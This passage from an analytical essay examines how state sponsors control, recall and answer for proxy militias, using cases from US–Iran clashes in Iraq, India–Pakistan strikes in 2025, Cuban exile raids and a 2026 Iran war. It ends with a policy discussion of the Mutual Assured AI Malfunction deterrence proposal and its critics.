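A sponsor therefore has an incentive to pose as a host. If the victim always punished, sponsors would stop attacking, and any remaining attacks would come from groups in host states, where punishment backfires. If it never punished, sponsors could attack freely. In equilibrium the victim punishes some of the time, mostly states of middling capacity such as Pakistan or Syria. It assumes that weak states are genuine hosts, and it spares strong ones because they are too valuable as trading partners. Bapat and colleagues studied sanctions, not air strikes, but bombing a host's police stations would presumably do similar damage. Their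 data also offer little evidence that sanctions alone can replace force. Governments imposed sanctions over foreign support for terrorists 15 times between 1945 and 2005. Four cases had a positive outcome, and in all four the sender also used or threatened military force.

An adversary can avoid having to judge the sponsor's intent by punishing the sponsor whenever its proxy kills, whatever the orders were. Courts apply a similar rule to some dangerous activities, so a tiger's owner is liable for a mauling however careful he was. Whether the rule deters depends on how much control the sponsor has over the proxy. In the first illustration, ordering limited harm cuts the chance of a death from 50% to 10%, so a sponsor that expects punishment for any death has a strong reason to give that order. If the proxy kills half the time whatever its orders, the sponsor gains nothing by ordering restraint,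 and cutting the group off would not recover the weapons it already has.

### From Kirkuk to Al Asad, 2019–20

The United States applied something close to this rule in the winter of 2019–20. In June 2019 The Washington Post reported that the Trump administration had privately warned Iran that it would respond militarily if Iran or its proxies killed even one American service member.

On 27 December 2019 more than 30 rockets hit K-1, an Iraqi base near Kirkuk, killing an American contractor and wounding four American soldiers. The contractor was a civilian interpreter, but Washington acted as if the same red line applied. It blamed Kataib Hezbollah, which denied responsibility, and two days later US aircraft struck five of the group's sites in Iraq and Syria, killing about 25 fighters. On 31 December militiamen and their supporters broke into the grounds of the US embassy in Baghdad and set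 fire to a reception area. On 3 January 2020 a US drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, and Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis, the founder of Kataib Hezbollah.

Within seven days of the attack, the United States had gone from striking the proxy to killing Soleimani, the most senior Iranian officer it could reach outside Iran. The Pentagon's statement accused him of orchestrating the attack of 27 December and planning new attacks on Americans. Washington published no evidence that he had intended anyone to die at K-1, and rockets fired at a whole base could easily have killed nobody. The identity of the attackers was also disputed. The following February, Iraqi officials told The New York Times that they suspected the Islamic State, which was active around the launch site, unlike Kataib Hezbollah. American officials insisted that their intelligence was solid but did not release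 it. A group that hoped to set Washington against Tehran would have had good reason to make the attack look like Kataib Hezbollah's work. In a version of Baliga and colleagues' model where attackers can imitate one another, those with the worst reputations are the most likely to be imitated.

Iran answered with its own forces, firing more than a dozen ballistic missiles at Al Asad and at a base in Erbil on 8 January after warning the Iraqi government. The missiles killed nobody, though doctors later diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 American soldiers. Iran's foreign minister said Iran had "concluded" its proportionate response, and President Trump chose not to strike again. By firing the missiles itself, Iran gave up any deniability, but it could pick the targets, give notice and declare the matter closed. It could not have relied on a militia to do any of these things.

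A few hours after the launches, an Iranian air-defence crew on alert for an American reprisal mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The crew belonged to the same regular forces, under one command, that had carried out the calibrated response that night.

The militias kept attacking after the United States killed Soleimani. On 11 March rockets hit Camp Taji, north of Baghdad, and killed two Americans and a Briton. The United States responded by bombing only Kataib Hezbollah's weapons stores. This reprisal was milder than the one that followed a single death in December, so Tehran could not have predicted the American response from the harm alone.

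### India's strikes of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen shot dead 26 civilians, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, which India regards as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim, blaming hackers. Pakistan denied involvement and offered to join a neutral investigation, but India rejected the offer.

On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, including the home bases of Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammad. The Indian government described the strikes as "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had hit no Pakistani military facilities. India was in effect trying to punish the proxy on the sponsor's soil without attacking the sponsor. Pakistan reported 31 civilian deaths, treated the strikes as an attack on the country, and announced that it had shot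 down Indian aircraft. India's choice of targets and its description of the strikes did not prevent escalation. Over the next three days the two sides exchanged drones, missiles and artillery fire, and by 10 May, when they agreed to a ceasefire, India was bombing Pakistani air bases.

The gunmen's intent was obvious, because they had shot unarmed people at close range, but it was unclear whether anyone in the Pakistani state had wanted the attack. India decided that its response would not depend on this. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. After the 2001 Parliament attack, by contrast, India did not strike across the border. Bapat and colleagues write that its prime minister appeared to accept that the militants had acted alone, once Musharraf promised to rein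 them in. If Musharraf was lying, India's restraint strengthened the groups he was backing.

Modi's rule resembles a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack from their territory, sanctioned or not. Baliga and colleagues object that an attack's origin is weak evidence of a government's guilt, so responding harshly to it raises the risk of punishing an innocent government. The rule also gives militants who want India and Pakistan to fight reason to think that one massacre may be enough. In practice India kept some discretion. It did not bomb Pakistan in the weeks after a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, although Indian investigators connected the suspects to Jaish-e-Mohammad.

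### When weak control or deniability helps

Weak control can be useful to a sponsor before anyone attacks. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, describes a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government's threat to start a disastrous war is hard to believe because the government will not want to carry it out. A warning that war might break out anyway, through panic, accident or someone else's mischief, can be more believable because the decision is not wholly the government's. Schelling's list of ways to raise this risk includes taking on "headstrong allies". A sponsor with a violent militia could thus deter an attack on its radar station because the adversary knows the sponsor might fail to restrain the militia.

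Schelling also shows when a risky threat stops being worthwhile. A driver who accelerates to frighten an armed hitchhiker may crash before the hitchhiker can throw away his gun, and a dog that bites trespassers may also bite innocent passers-by. Suppose the adversary gains 1 if it defies the threat without being attacked and loses *X* if the militia attacks. It gives way if π, the chance of an attack after defiance, is above 1/(1 + X). But the militia may also attack an adversary that has given way, with probability aπ. The sponsor gains 1 if the adversary complies and no attack follows, and loses *Y* if the militia attacks anyway, so the threat is worth making only if π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). With *X* at 4 and *Y* at 9, π has to be above 20% and below 10% divided by *a*. This is possible only if *a* is under one half, so the militia must be more than twice as likely to attack a defiant adversary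 as a compliant one.

Looser control raises π, which strengthens the threat, but it will often raise *a* as well, because a militia that ignores its sponsor attacks for its own reasons. Nujaba kept claiming attacks after Iran had asked for quiet. The adversary gains little by complying when it faces such a group. The threat is also of little use once the radar station has been destroyed, because the sponsor then needs to inflict a particular amount of harm, and a militia known for recklessness is poorly suited to that.

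If a sponsor may not control its agents, Schelling thinks it prudent for the adversary to threaten a risk of war, such as one chance in twenty, instead of certain war. The adversary then runs only that risk if the agents act regardless, and the smaller threat may still deter whatever the sponsor does control. In 2019 the United States warned that it would certainly respond to a death, so when the contractor died, it had to act or lose credibility.

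Deniability can also help after an attack, if both governments prefer to pretend the sponsor wasn't involved. *Secret Wars* (Carson, 2018) argues that powerful states hide their part in foreign wars largely to keep those wars limited, and that their rivals often find out and help to hide it. Carson calls this collusion, though Lawfare's review notes that he mostly means tacit cooperation. In the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fight in the air war or man anti-aircraft guns. American intelligence soon noticed, and Washington kept quiet.

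Silence protects both governments from publics that would demand retaliation. A rival that hides its actions also signals that it wants the conflict to stay small, which partly solves the sponsor's problem of getting credit for restraint while denying involvement. In H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), Carson cites recent episodes between the United States and Iran in which covert reactions seemed to show a wish to calm things down and overt ones seemed to invite a wider conflict. By John Schuessler's count in the same roundtable, Carson's theory accounted for 12 of the 16 interventions in *Secret Wars*.

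The reviewers also identify weak points. Schuessler suspects that pretence works in proxy wars because the great powers can tolerate losing them, and he would not expect it to work over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks points out that a leader who responds in secret may look passive at home, which is particularly dangerous for a democratic leader. Carson accepts that exposure weakens the effect but thinks some of it survives. American aid to the Afghan rebels in the 1980s, for example, was widely reported but stayed officially unacknowledged.

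Proxies also make pretence harder to keep up. The Soviet pilots did not boast about their victories, but a militia competing for recruits usually will. The adversary can keep quiet about a damaged hangar but not about the deaths of its citizens, because their families and newspapers will want to know who killed them. On Bapat and colleagues' reasoning, silence also gives the sponsor more reason to order another attack, because it got away with the first. Pretence therefore works best when the proxy does roughly what its sponsor wants and kills few people. After Pahalgam, the Indian press published the names and photographs of the 26 dead within a day, and no Indian government could have acted as if it did not know whom to blame.

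## Calling proxies off

A sponsor that sees its proxy heading for overshoot can try to stop one planned attack or a whole campaign. Such an attempt is called a *recall*. Iran made one after Tower 22, when it asked the Iraqi militias to stop.

### What has to go right

Suppose a militia plans to fly a drone at a radar station tonight, and six technicians have moved their beds next to the antenna. To save them, the militia's sponsor has to learn of the danger, get a message to the commander who can cancel the launch, and convince him that the message is genuine. The sponsor also needs something to withhold if he refuses, and the commander needs a way to stop without disgracing himself in front of his fighters. If each of these five conditions has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. If one of them has only a 50% chance, the figure drops to 33%.

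A sponsor that keeps its officers away from the fighters to protect its deniability will find it hard to learn of a planned attack in time to stop it. If it first hears of the attack in the news, it can only prevent later ones. The American base at Tower 22 received word of a planned attack about an hour and a half before the drone hit. An Iranian officer who heard at the same moment would have had that long to wake a militia leader and have him reach a launch crew in the desert.

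The person who answers the sponsor's call may not command the crew that would fire. Umbrella groups make this worse, because a leader who agrees to stop speaks only for his own faction. The sponsor may not know which faction is about to fire.

A proxy also has to judge whether its sponsor wants it to stop. A sponsor that wants deniability condemns or disowns attacks in public whether or not it ordered them, so the proxy's commander cannot rely on its public calls for calm. The sponsor must send the order to stop privately, through someone he trusts, and it may be unwilling to do so. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat quoted by the Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, thought the militias had decided on their attacks of 2023–24 themselves. In his view, Iran could not talk them out of it without contradicting its own slogans.

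Threats to withhold support are also less effective when the proxy has other income. The Iraqi state pays many of Iran's Iraqi partners as members of the Popular Mobilization Forces. Kataib Hezbollah may also have made money from oil. *Jurf Al-Sakhr*, an article by the Iraqi outlet Shafaq News, cites a member of parliament's estimate that smugglers could be taking up to 900,000 litres a day from the district the group controlled. Kataib Hezbollah calls the smuggling allegations fabricated.

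Finally, a commander who has promised revenge needs an explanation for stopping. Kataib Hezbollah's January 2024 statement gave its leader one by insisting that the group had acted of its own free will. A sponsor can help by letting the proxy claim a victory or blame someone else for the pause. A public order to stop would reassure the adversary most, but it makes the proxy look like a servant.

### The Cuban exiles, 1962–63

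The United States faced the same difficulties as a sponsor. In 1962 the CIA was sending Cuban exiles from Florida into Cuba to carry out sabotage under Operation Mongoose. In October, during the Cuban missile crisis, William Harvey, the CIA officer in charge of the exiles, prepared to land about sixty men on the island. Attorney General Robert Kennedy later recalled that he knew nothing about it until one of the exiles sent him word that the men didn't mind going but wanted to be sure he thought it worthwhile.

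The White House stopped the landings, but some teams had already left. On 30 October the committee that supervised Mongoose ordered a halt to all sabotage, according to the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the CIA in 1975 using government files. Nine days later, one of the teams already in Cuba reportedly blew up a factory. The explosion is much less well documented than the halt order. The main source for it is *Reflections on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989) by Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis. Another team had landed in October to sabotage the Matahambre copper mine, but it failed and Cuba captured its leader.

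If Garthoff is right, the attack came while Washington was still pressing Moscow to remove its bombers from Cuba, and a Soviet leader who heard of it could easily have thought President Kennedy had ordered it. The sponsor was a superpower with its own officers in charge, and the proxy had not disobeyed. The recall failed because men hiding in enemy territory were hard to contact, and the sponsor knew how many it had to contact only because a worried exile had spoken up.

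The raids of March 1963 were a different problem, because the raiders belonged to exile groups outside the CIA's control. On 17 March two groups, one of them Alpha 66, attacked the Soviet ship *Lgov* and a Soviet camp on the Cuban coast. Nine days later Commandos L damaged the freighter *Baku*. The United States had trained many Cuban exiles, paid for their political leadership and let them live and arm themselves on its territory, so Moscow held it responsible.

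Washington had some leverage over the raiders because their boats used harbours in Florida and the Bahamas. At the end of March it announced that it would stop raids from its territory. It strengthened coastal patrols, and Britain detained raiders in the Bahamas. In a letter of 11 April, now public, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he was acting to halt the attacks, which he called private and contrary to American law. The crackdown made raids harder but did not end them, even though Washington could police departure points in Florida with its own coastguard, which few sponsors can do.

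The 1963 US crackdown on raids against Cuba also humiliated the exiles. José Miró Cardona, the head of the exile council that Washington funded, resigned in protest in April. In June Kennedy approved a new CIA sabotage programme, which let some exiles keep fighting under closer supervision. Even so, in September 1964 a CIA-funded group mistook a Spanish freighter, the *Sierra Aránzazu*, for a Cuban ship and attacked it, killing three of the crew.

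### When the sponsor's leaders die

Proxies are more likely to obey an order to stop when it comes from someone they know. Soleimani had dealt with militia commanders across the region for years, and Muhandis, who died with him in 2020, did more than any other Iraqi to connect them with Iran. According to Stimson's analysis, Soleimani's death significantly reduced Iran's ability to coordinate the militias, and US intelligence officials cited there saw Tehran's control diminish afterwards.

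In July 2021, AP reported that Qaani had asked the leaders of the Iraqi factions to keep calm during nuclear talks between Iran and the United States. One of them objected that they could not stay quiet while the deaths of Soleimani and Muhandis went unavenged. The killings had therefore made it harder for Iran to call the militias off, both by removing Soleimani, who had the most authority to do so, and by giving the militias a reason to refuse.

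The loss of control is easy to overstate. Stimson cites Hamas's attack of October 2023 as an example of Iran's weaker hold, but Hamas had already broken with Iran over the Syrian civil war while Soleimani was alive. The Iraqi militias were also firing rockets at American bases before he died, so their discipline wasn't perfect then either. In 2024 Qaani still quieted most of the militias within days.

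On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kataib Hezbollah and Nujaba had professed loyalty to him. Long War Journal, an American publication that follows militant groups, reports that the two militias and Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada announced they were joining the war. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq claimed 16 drone attacks that day.

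The militias were almost certainly not waiting for orders from Khamenei's successor. Khamenei's death gave them a reason to retaliate, and they also had a grievance at home. At 11:50 that morning, unidentified aircraft bombed Jurf al-Sakhar, Kataib Hezbollah's stronghold south of Baghdad, and killed two people. The militias cited both the attack on Iran and violations of Iraq's sovereignty as reasons for their attacks.

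The Iraqi factions' earlier behaviour suggests that the strikes on Iraq mattered. When Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, the factions attacked neither Israel nor American bases. In an interview for Shafaq News' *Iran calls for a response without borders*, Emad al-Musafer, an analyst close to Iraq's ruling coalition, attributes this to the absence of strikes on Iraq and says the factions fought in 2026 once their own sites and commanders had been hit. Khamenei's killing and the strikes on Iraq came on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects with much confidence. But there is little sign that the militias stopped heeding Tehran after his death. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and when Kataib Hezbollah nearly fought the Iraqi government that November, Qaani again arrived to prevent it.

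### The Iraqi militias at war

After the 16 attacks of 28 February, the Islamic Resistance in Iraq claimed 21 operations on 1 March, 28 on 2 March and 27 on 3 March (Long War Journal, *Iraqi Shiite militias claim attacks on US bases*). The group did not say what it had hit. The US military counted more than 600 attempted attacks on American citizens and facilities from February through April, according to Long War Journal (2026). That is about ten a day, roughly six times the pace of the campaign that led to the Tower 22 attack.

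Attacks continue while a recall order travels, so more of them occur before it arrives when the pace is higher. If a sponsor needs three days to reach every commander, about five more attacks happen at the earlier pace and about 30 at the later one. If 0.6% of attacks kill an American, as estimated above, the chance of at least one more such death during those three days rises from 3% to 17%. The 0.6% comes from a different campaign, so the comparison is only illustrative.

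Iran's other partners were slower to respond. Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen took only limited action at first. The response in Iraq was also less widespread than the militias' claims suggested. A Reuters investigation, published in the Deccan Herald as *Iran's Revolutionary Guards set up covert Iraqi cells to attack Gulf neighbors*, found no mass mobilisation of Iran's proxies there. Several powerful factions had been signalling since 2025 that they were ready to disarm and focus on politics. Iran's difficulty with these groups was apparently in getting them to start attacks.

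According to Reuters' eight Iraqi sources, the Revolutionary Guards responded by setting up three or four cells of about ten elite fighters each. Some members came from the Islamic Resistance in Iraq, but the cells reported directly to the Guards, not to the militias. Three of the sources said the cells launched at least seven drone attacks between 20 April and 17 May, three on Kuwait, two on Saudi Arabia and two on the United Arab Emirates. Reuters could not verify these accounts.

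In the model of control, the Guards chose proxies with a lower *b*, or at least one closer to their own wishes, and a higher *L*. Iraqi officials thought the cells also helped preserve deniability by drawing blame away from the established militias. Supervision and secrecy usually conflict, but a group of ten people may allow more of both than a militia of thousands, because it has few members to monitor and no public following to impress. However, such a small group can do less, and the host government has nobody to negotiate with.

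The cells could still attack a kind of target that their sponsor wanted to avoid. On 17 May, a drone caused a fire at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and Iraqi authorities were investigating whether it had come from Iraq. Published evidence does not establish whether one of the cells launched it or what the launch crew meant to hit.

### Who directed the July attacks

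Washington and Tehran signed an interim agreement in June, but fighting resumed in July over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. From 26 to 28 July, drones from Iraq attacked Saudi Arabia, and militias also targeted Iraq's Kurdistan Region. On the evening of 28 July, American and Saudi aircraft struck militia logistics and weapons sites in eastern Iraq. US Central Command said the strikes were a response to more than 30 drone attacks in 72 hours, all "IRGC-directed" (the IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guards). The Popular Mobilization Forces said at least 20 of their members had died.

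Several things favour the American claim. The attacks came as Iran's own fighting with the United States resumed, and they hit a Gulf state that worked with the American military. Thirty attacks in three days suggest some coordination. The Guards had already used Iraqi cells against Saudi Arabia that spring, if Reuters' sources were right. A photo caption in Al-Monitor's *Renewed Iraq attacks test Zaidi’s push to disarm Iran-backed militias* (2026) cites the Popular Mobilization Forces as saying that Iranians were among the dead. The presence of Iranians at a weapons site would show that the Guards were close to the militias, but not that the Guards chose the targets.

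The militias also had reasons of their own. Iraq's prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, had taken office in May and promised to disarm them by 30 September. On 24 July his troops went to search a Nujaba compound near Baghdad for drones and missiles. Nujaba's fighters surrounded them and fired warning shots, and the Popular Mobilization Forces ordered their own men on the raid to pull back. The drone attacks began two days later. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Militia Drones Raise Iraq’s Cost of Regional Conflict* (2026) reports that observers wondered whether the incidents of those two months were meant to derail Zaidi's outreach to Washington and the Arab capitals. The leader of Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada had also backed the Houthis' attempt to blockade Saudi Arabia. Muqtada al-Sadr, a Shia cleric with a large following who is a rival of these groups, condemned the air strikes but accused "brazen militias" of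 dragging Iraq into a useless war.

The two sets of motives are compatible. "Directed" could mean that an Iranian officer ordered each launch, that the Guards named Saudi Arabia as the target and left the rest to the militias, or that they supplied drones and raised no objection. The published evidence makes Iranian approval likely but does not show how closely the Guards managed the attacks. Washington also had a reason to prefer the strongest wording. Accusing Iran of directing the attacks let it treat the drones as part of its war with Iran, whereas blaming a local quarrel would have made the strikes an intervention in Iraqi politics.

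Being blamed mattered less to Iran than it had in 2024. Iran was already fighting the United States, so a militia that went too far could not start a war Iran had been avoiding. But it still wanted to limit its quarrels with the Gulf states. On 26 November a drone attack in Kuwait killed two Italian technicians. According to The New Indian Express's *Two Italians killed in drone attack in Kuwait* (2026), Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran, whose foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied any role and offered a joint investigation. If Iraqi cells had been attacking Kuwait for the Guards that spring, the fact that the drones were Iranian-made does not show who launched them, and Araghchi's denial could be true of Iran's own forces but misleading about its proxies.

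### The autumn pause

The air strikes did not disarm any militia. In September the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused Kataib Hezbollah of attacking Saudi Arabia's main oil pipeline, according to Iraq Monitor's *The Militia Digest* (2026). Zaidi missed his deadline of 30 September. Georgy and Rasheed (2026) note in *Why is Iraq unable to disarm Iran's militia allies?* that several militias offered to disarm in 2025, when they feared an American attack, but never did. Iranian officials reportedly urged Baghdad not to disarm the factions, according to Kurdistan24's *Iran Presses Iraq Against Disarming Armed Groups, Sources Say* (2026).

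On 30 September the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from Iraq. *US troops complete Iraq exit, as Iran and its allies celebrate* (Salem and Tamimi, 2026) describes Tehran's pleasure at this. The next day Zaidi began a 90-day period in which the factions would halt attacks in return for assurances that the United States would not strike them. He moved the deadline for handing over weapons to the end of June 2027.

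By early November, Shafaq News knew of no attacks on US sites since the pause began. A Kataib Hezbollah official confirmed that the Islamic Resistance in Iraq had stopped operations inside the country "until further notice". This pause met most of the conditions for a recall. The faction leaders knew when it began and feared that the US would strike them if they broke it. The departure of American troops, which they had demanded for years, let them present the pause as a victory.

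Baghdad, however, rather than Iran, arranged this recall, and American threats helped enforce it, so it provides little evidence about Tehran's authority. The recall was also incomplete. Shafaq News' *Iraq's armed factions dispute arms deals as June 2027 deadline looms* reports that a US diplomat complained of an attempted drone attack on the American embassy, and that Iraqi forces arrested three members of the Popular Mobilization Forces with 35 rockets. Official counts of the factions that had accepted the disarmament plan kept changing. When Iraq's foreign minister listed Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada among them, the group denied it within the day. On 12 November, The National's *No deadline for disarming militias this year, says Iraqi Prime Minister's aide* (2026) quoted Iraq's national security adviser as saying that two groups were "still a bit rigid".

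Kataib Hezbollah, one of the two groups still holding out, came close to fighting the Iraqi state. After the allegations of oil smuggling, Zaidi gave it until 20 November to hand over security in Jurf al-Sakhar, and his forces gathered around the district. A Kataib Hezbollah official said the group would not leave, "not even over our dead bodies". According to Shafaq News' political sources, the supreme leader sent Qaani to Iraq to prevent a clash. On 19 November Kataib Hezbollah's leader ordered his fighters off alert, and on the 20th government forces entered the district without resistance.

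Accounts of Qaani's part differ. Alhurra's *Iraqi Sources* (2026), citing unnamed members of the ruling coalition, reported on the 17th that he and Zaidi had already agreed on a withdrawal. According to three Iraqi sources cited by AFP in Yeni Safak's *Iraqi forces enter Iran-backed Kataeb Hezbollah stronghold*, he had helped calm the dispute. An Iranian newspaper, in Tehran Times' *Iraq’s government and Kataib Hezbollah agree on middle ground*, credited several mediators, including Iraqi Shia leaders who had been carrying terms to the group. As in 2024, Iran's order and pressure from within Iraq came at the same time.

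The terms show how much a proxy can extract for standing down. Kataib Hezbollah kept its weapons and set much of its own timetable. Some of its fighters were to stay alongside government fighters, while others were to move with the arsenal to a town on the Syrian border. A member of the group told AFP that it had "allowed the government a way out", presenting a concession as a favour. The bargain avoided a battle but left the group able to fight later. In his stand-down order, the leader also told his men to keep improving their equipment and training.

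### Instructions given in advance

A sponsor that expects to lose its leaders or its communications can give its forces instructions beforehand. Early in the 2026 war, Araghchi reportedly described Iranian units as isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. He had a reason to say so, because Iran was hitting neighbouring states and the explanation distanced the government from particular strikes. His remark concerned Iran's regular forces and does not establish that the militias had similar instructions.

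By November Iran was publicly asking its partners for broad retaliation. Mojtaba Khamenei ordered his commanders to respond immediately to any threat, and Qaani said allied commanders were carrying out a directive for responses without geographical limits. The Iraqi factions set their own conditions. Harakat Ansar Allah al-Awfiya, the group the State Department tied to the Tower 22 strike, said it would stay neutral unless someone used Iraqi territory to attack Iran. Its spokesman added that if this happened repeatedly, the decision would pass to a "higher leadership of the resistance".

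Advance instructions change what silence means. When a proxy attacks only on request, a lost connection stops the attacks. When it has instructions to keep attacking until told otherwise, a lost connection keeps them going, and the sponsor has to reach every commander to end them. An adversary that kills the sponsor's officers or jams their communications would then be prolonging the campaign. A cautious sponsor could limit the danger by giving its instructions an expiry date, so that attacks lapse unless someone renews them. (This is an inference from the steps of recall, and no published account describes Iran doing it.)

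Zaidi's 90-day truce expires at the end of December 2026, and unless someone extends it, the factions will then have no agreement to hold back. At the end of November the United States and Iran had still not settled their conflict. Iran told an Iraqi envoy that it was ready to end the war on its own conditions, according to Yeni Safak's *Araghchi urges Iraq to block attacks on Iran from territory*, while Washington was threatening to resume it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fears of Armed Factions Spiraling Out of Control in Renewed War Spur Iraqi Contacts* (2026) reports that Iraqi officials feared the factions could get out of control in a new round of fighting, and were trying through intermediaries to persuade them to stay neutral before it began.

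Research on civil wars suggests that a sponsor can end a proxy's campaign without ending its capacity for another. In *The Legacy of Foreign Patrons* (2017), the political scientist Niklas Karlén found that civil wars were more likely to restart in the short term if the rebels had previously had a foreign state's support. Former sponsors leave weapons and contacts behind, and the rebels may expect the help to return. The finding concerns rebels fighting their own governments, whereas most of the Iraqi factions are part of their government. But it fits the factions' record, since the promises of 2025 lasted only until the next war.

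## Attacks on AI projects and the problem of a matching response

Governments often misjudge how to respond to attacks on soldiers and territory despite long experience, and they have almost no experience of responding to an attack on an AI project. The closest things to evidence are a proposal for threatening such projects, which strategists have debated since 2025, and the 2026 Iran war, in which data centres were targeted for other reasons.

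### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. A careless project might also lose control of its AI, endangering its rivals too. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds. If every AI power expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

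The proposal has its own escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, to find out what a rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage. A hacker or an insider might spoil a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data, and the engineers might blame an ordinary fault. Then come open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missiles or bombs on the data centre itself. The last step is wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

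Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this ladder to one another in advance, so that each government knows the others are ready to sabotage AI projects and does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. A known ladder gives the threatened state a chance to back down between steps, as David Abecassis notes in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that states build AI data centres in remote places, learn to tell dangerous projects from sites that only run consumer services, and accept some form of inspection.

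The ladder ranks what an attacker may do to a project but does not cover what the injured state may do in return. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because states act before a rival succeeds and not after an attack. They argue that it also doesn't depend on knowing who did the damage, since the risk of sabotage deters developers either way. That seems right as an account of what might deter a developer, but a government whose project has just failed will still want to respond, and will have to decide for itself what counts as an equal harm.

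Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. On that view the sabotage is already the response, and retaliating for it is a new attack. The injured government, which may think it was only training a model, will see the sabotage as the first blow. A reply that looks equal to one side would then look like escalation to the other, even if both agreed exactly on the damage. (This last step is an inference, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss it.)

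### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever doing anything that obviously justified an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is at least one usable trigger, a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. They expect such a project to need months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Abecassis thinks it could get there much faster, and that a trigger so close to the danger leaves no margin for error.

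Hendrycks and Khoja add that a line need not be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. The example supports their case on deterrence, but a vague line doesn't help a government decide whether a particular act of sabotage has crossed it.

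Rivals may also misjudge each other's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages a suspected superintelligence project, when the chips were actually for a national cloud computing service. Washington could also miss a real breakthrough that needed few chips. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM also encourages governments to treat sabotage as a normal response to suspicion.

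Sabotage may not stop an AI project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the two tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other and both kept building, only more slowly. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that halting a programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be worthwhile even if it only delays a rival, because the rival must spend money on defences instead of research.

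The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks), agree that deterrence would delay AI and not stop it, because algorithms and chips will keep improving until developers no longer need huge data centres. They are more worried about projects getting better at resisting hackers and insiders, since a rival that can no longer sabotage quietly has only missiles left. It might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that the most advanced model was training there, and so risk nuclear war.

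They do not conclude that states should give up on deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they say they cannot determine which risk is greater. They prefer agreements to either option, but deterrence might buy time to reach those agreements and to do safety research.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the arguments on both sides, Delaney puts rough numbers on the proposal. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they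 imply a 40% chance that the United States would not back down after such attacks, in which case it would be looking for a response.

Delaney suggests that states that would rather race than accept MAIM could publicly commit themselves to severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar strategy, in which a state promises "massive retaliation" and hides the status of its own project. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines. Both strategies are the opposite of a calibrated response because they deter by threatening more harm than the attack caused.

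Two RAND papers from 2026 recommend resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Resilience would also reduce the problem of retaliation, since a state whose AI project is set back a week instead of a year is under less pressure to hit back. But it conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters warn that heavy defences around an AI project can look like a drastic escalation.

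### Data centres in the Iran war

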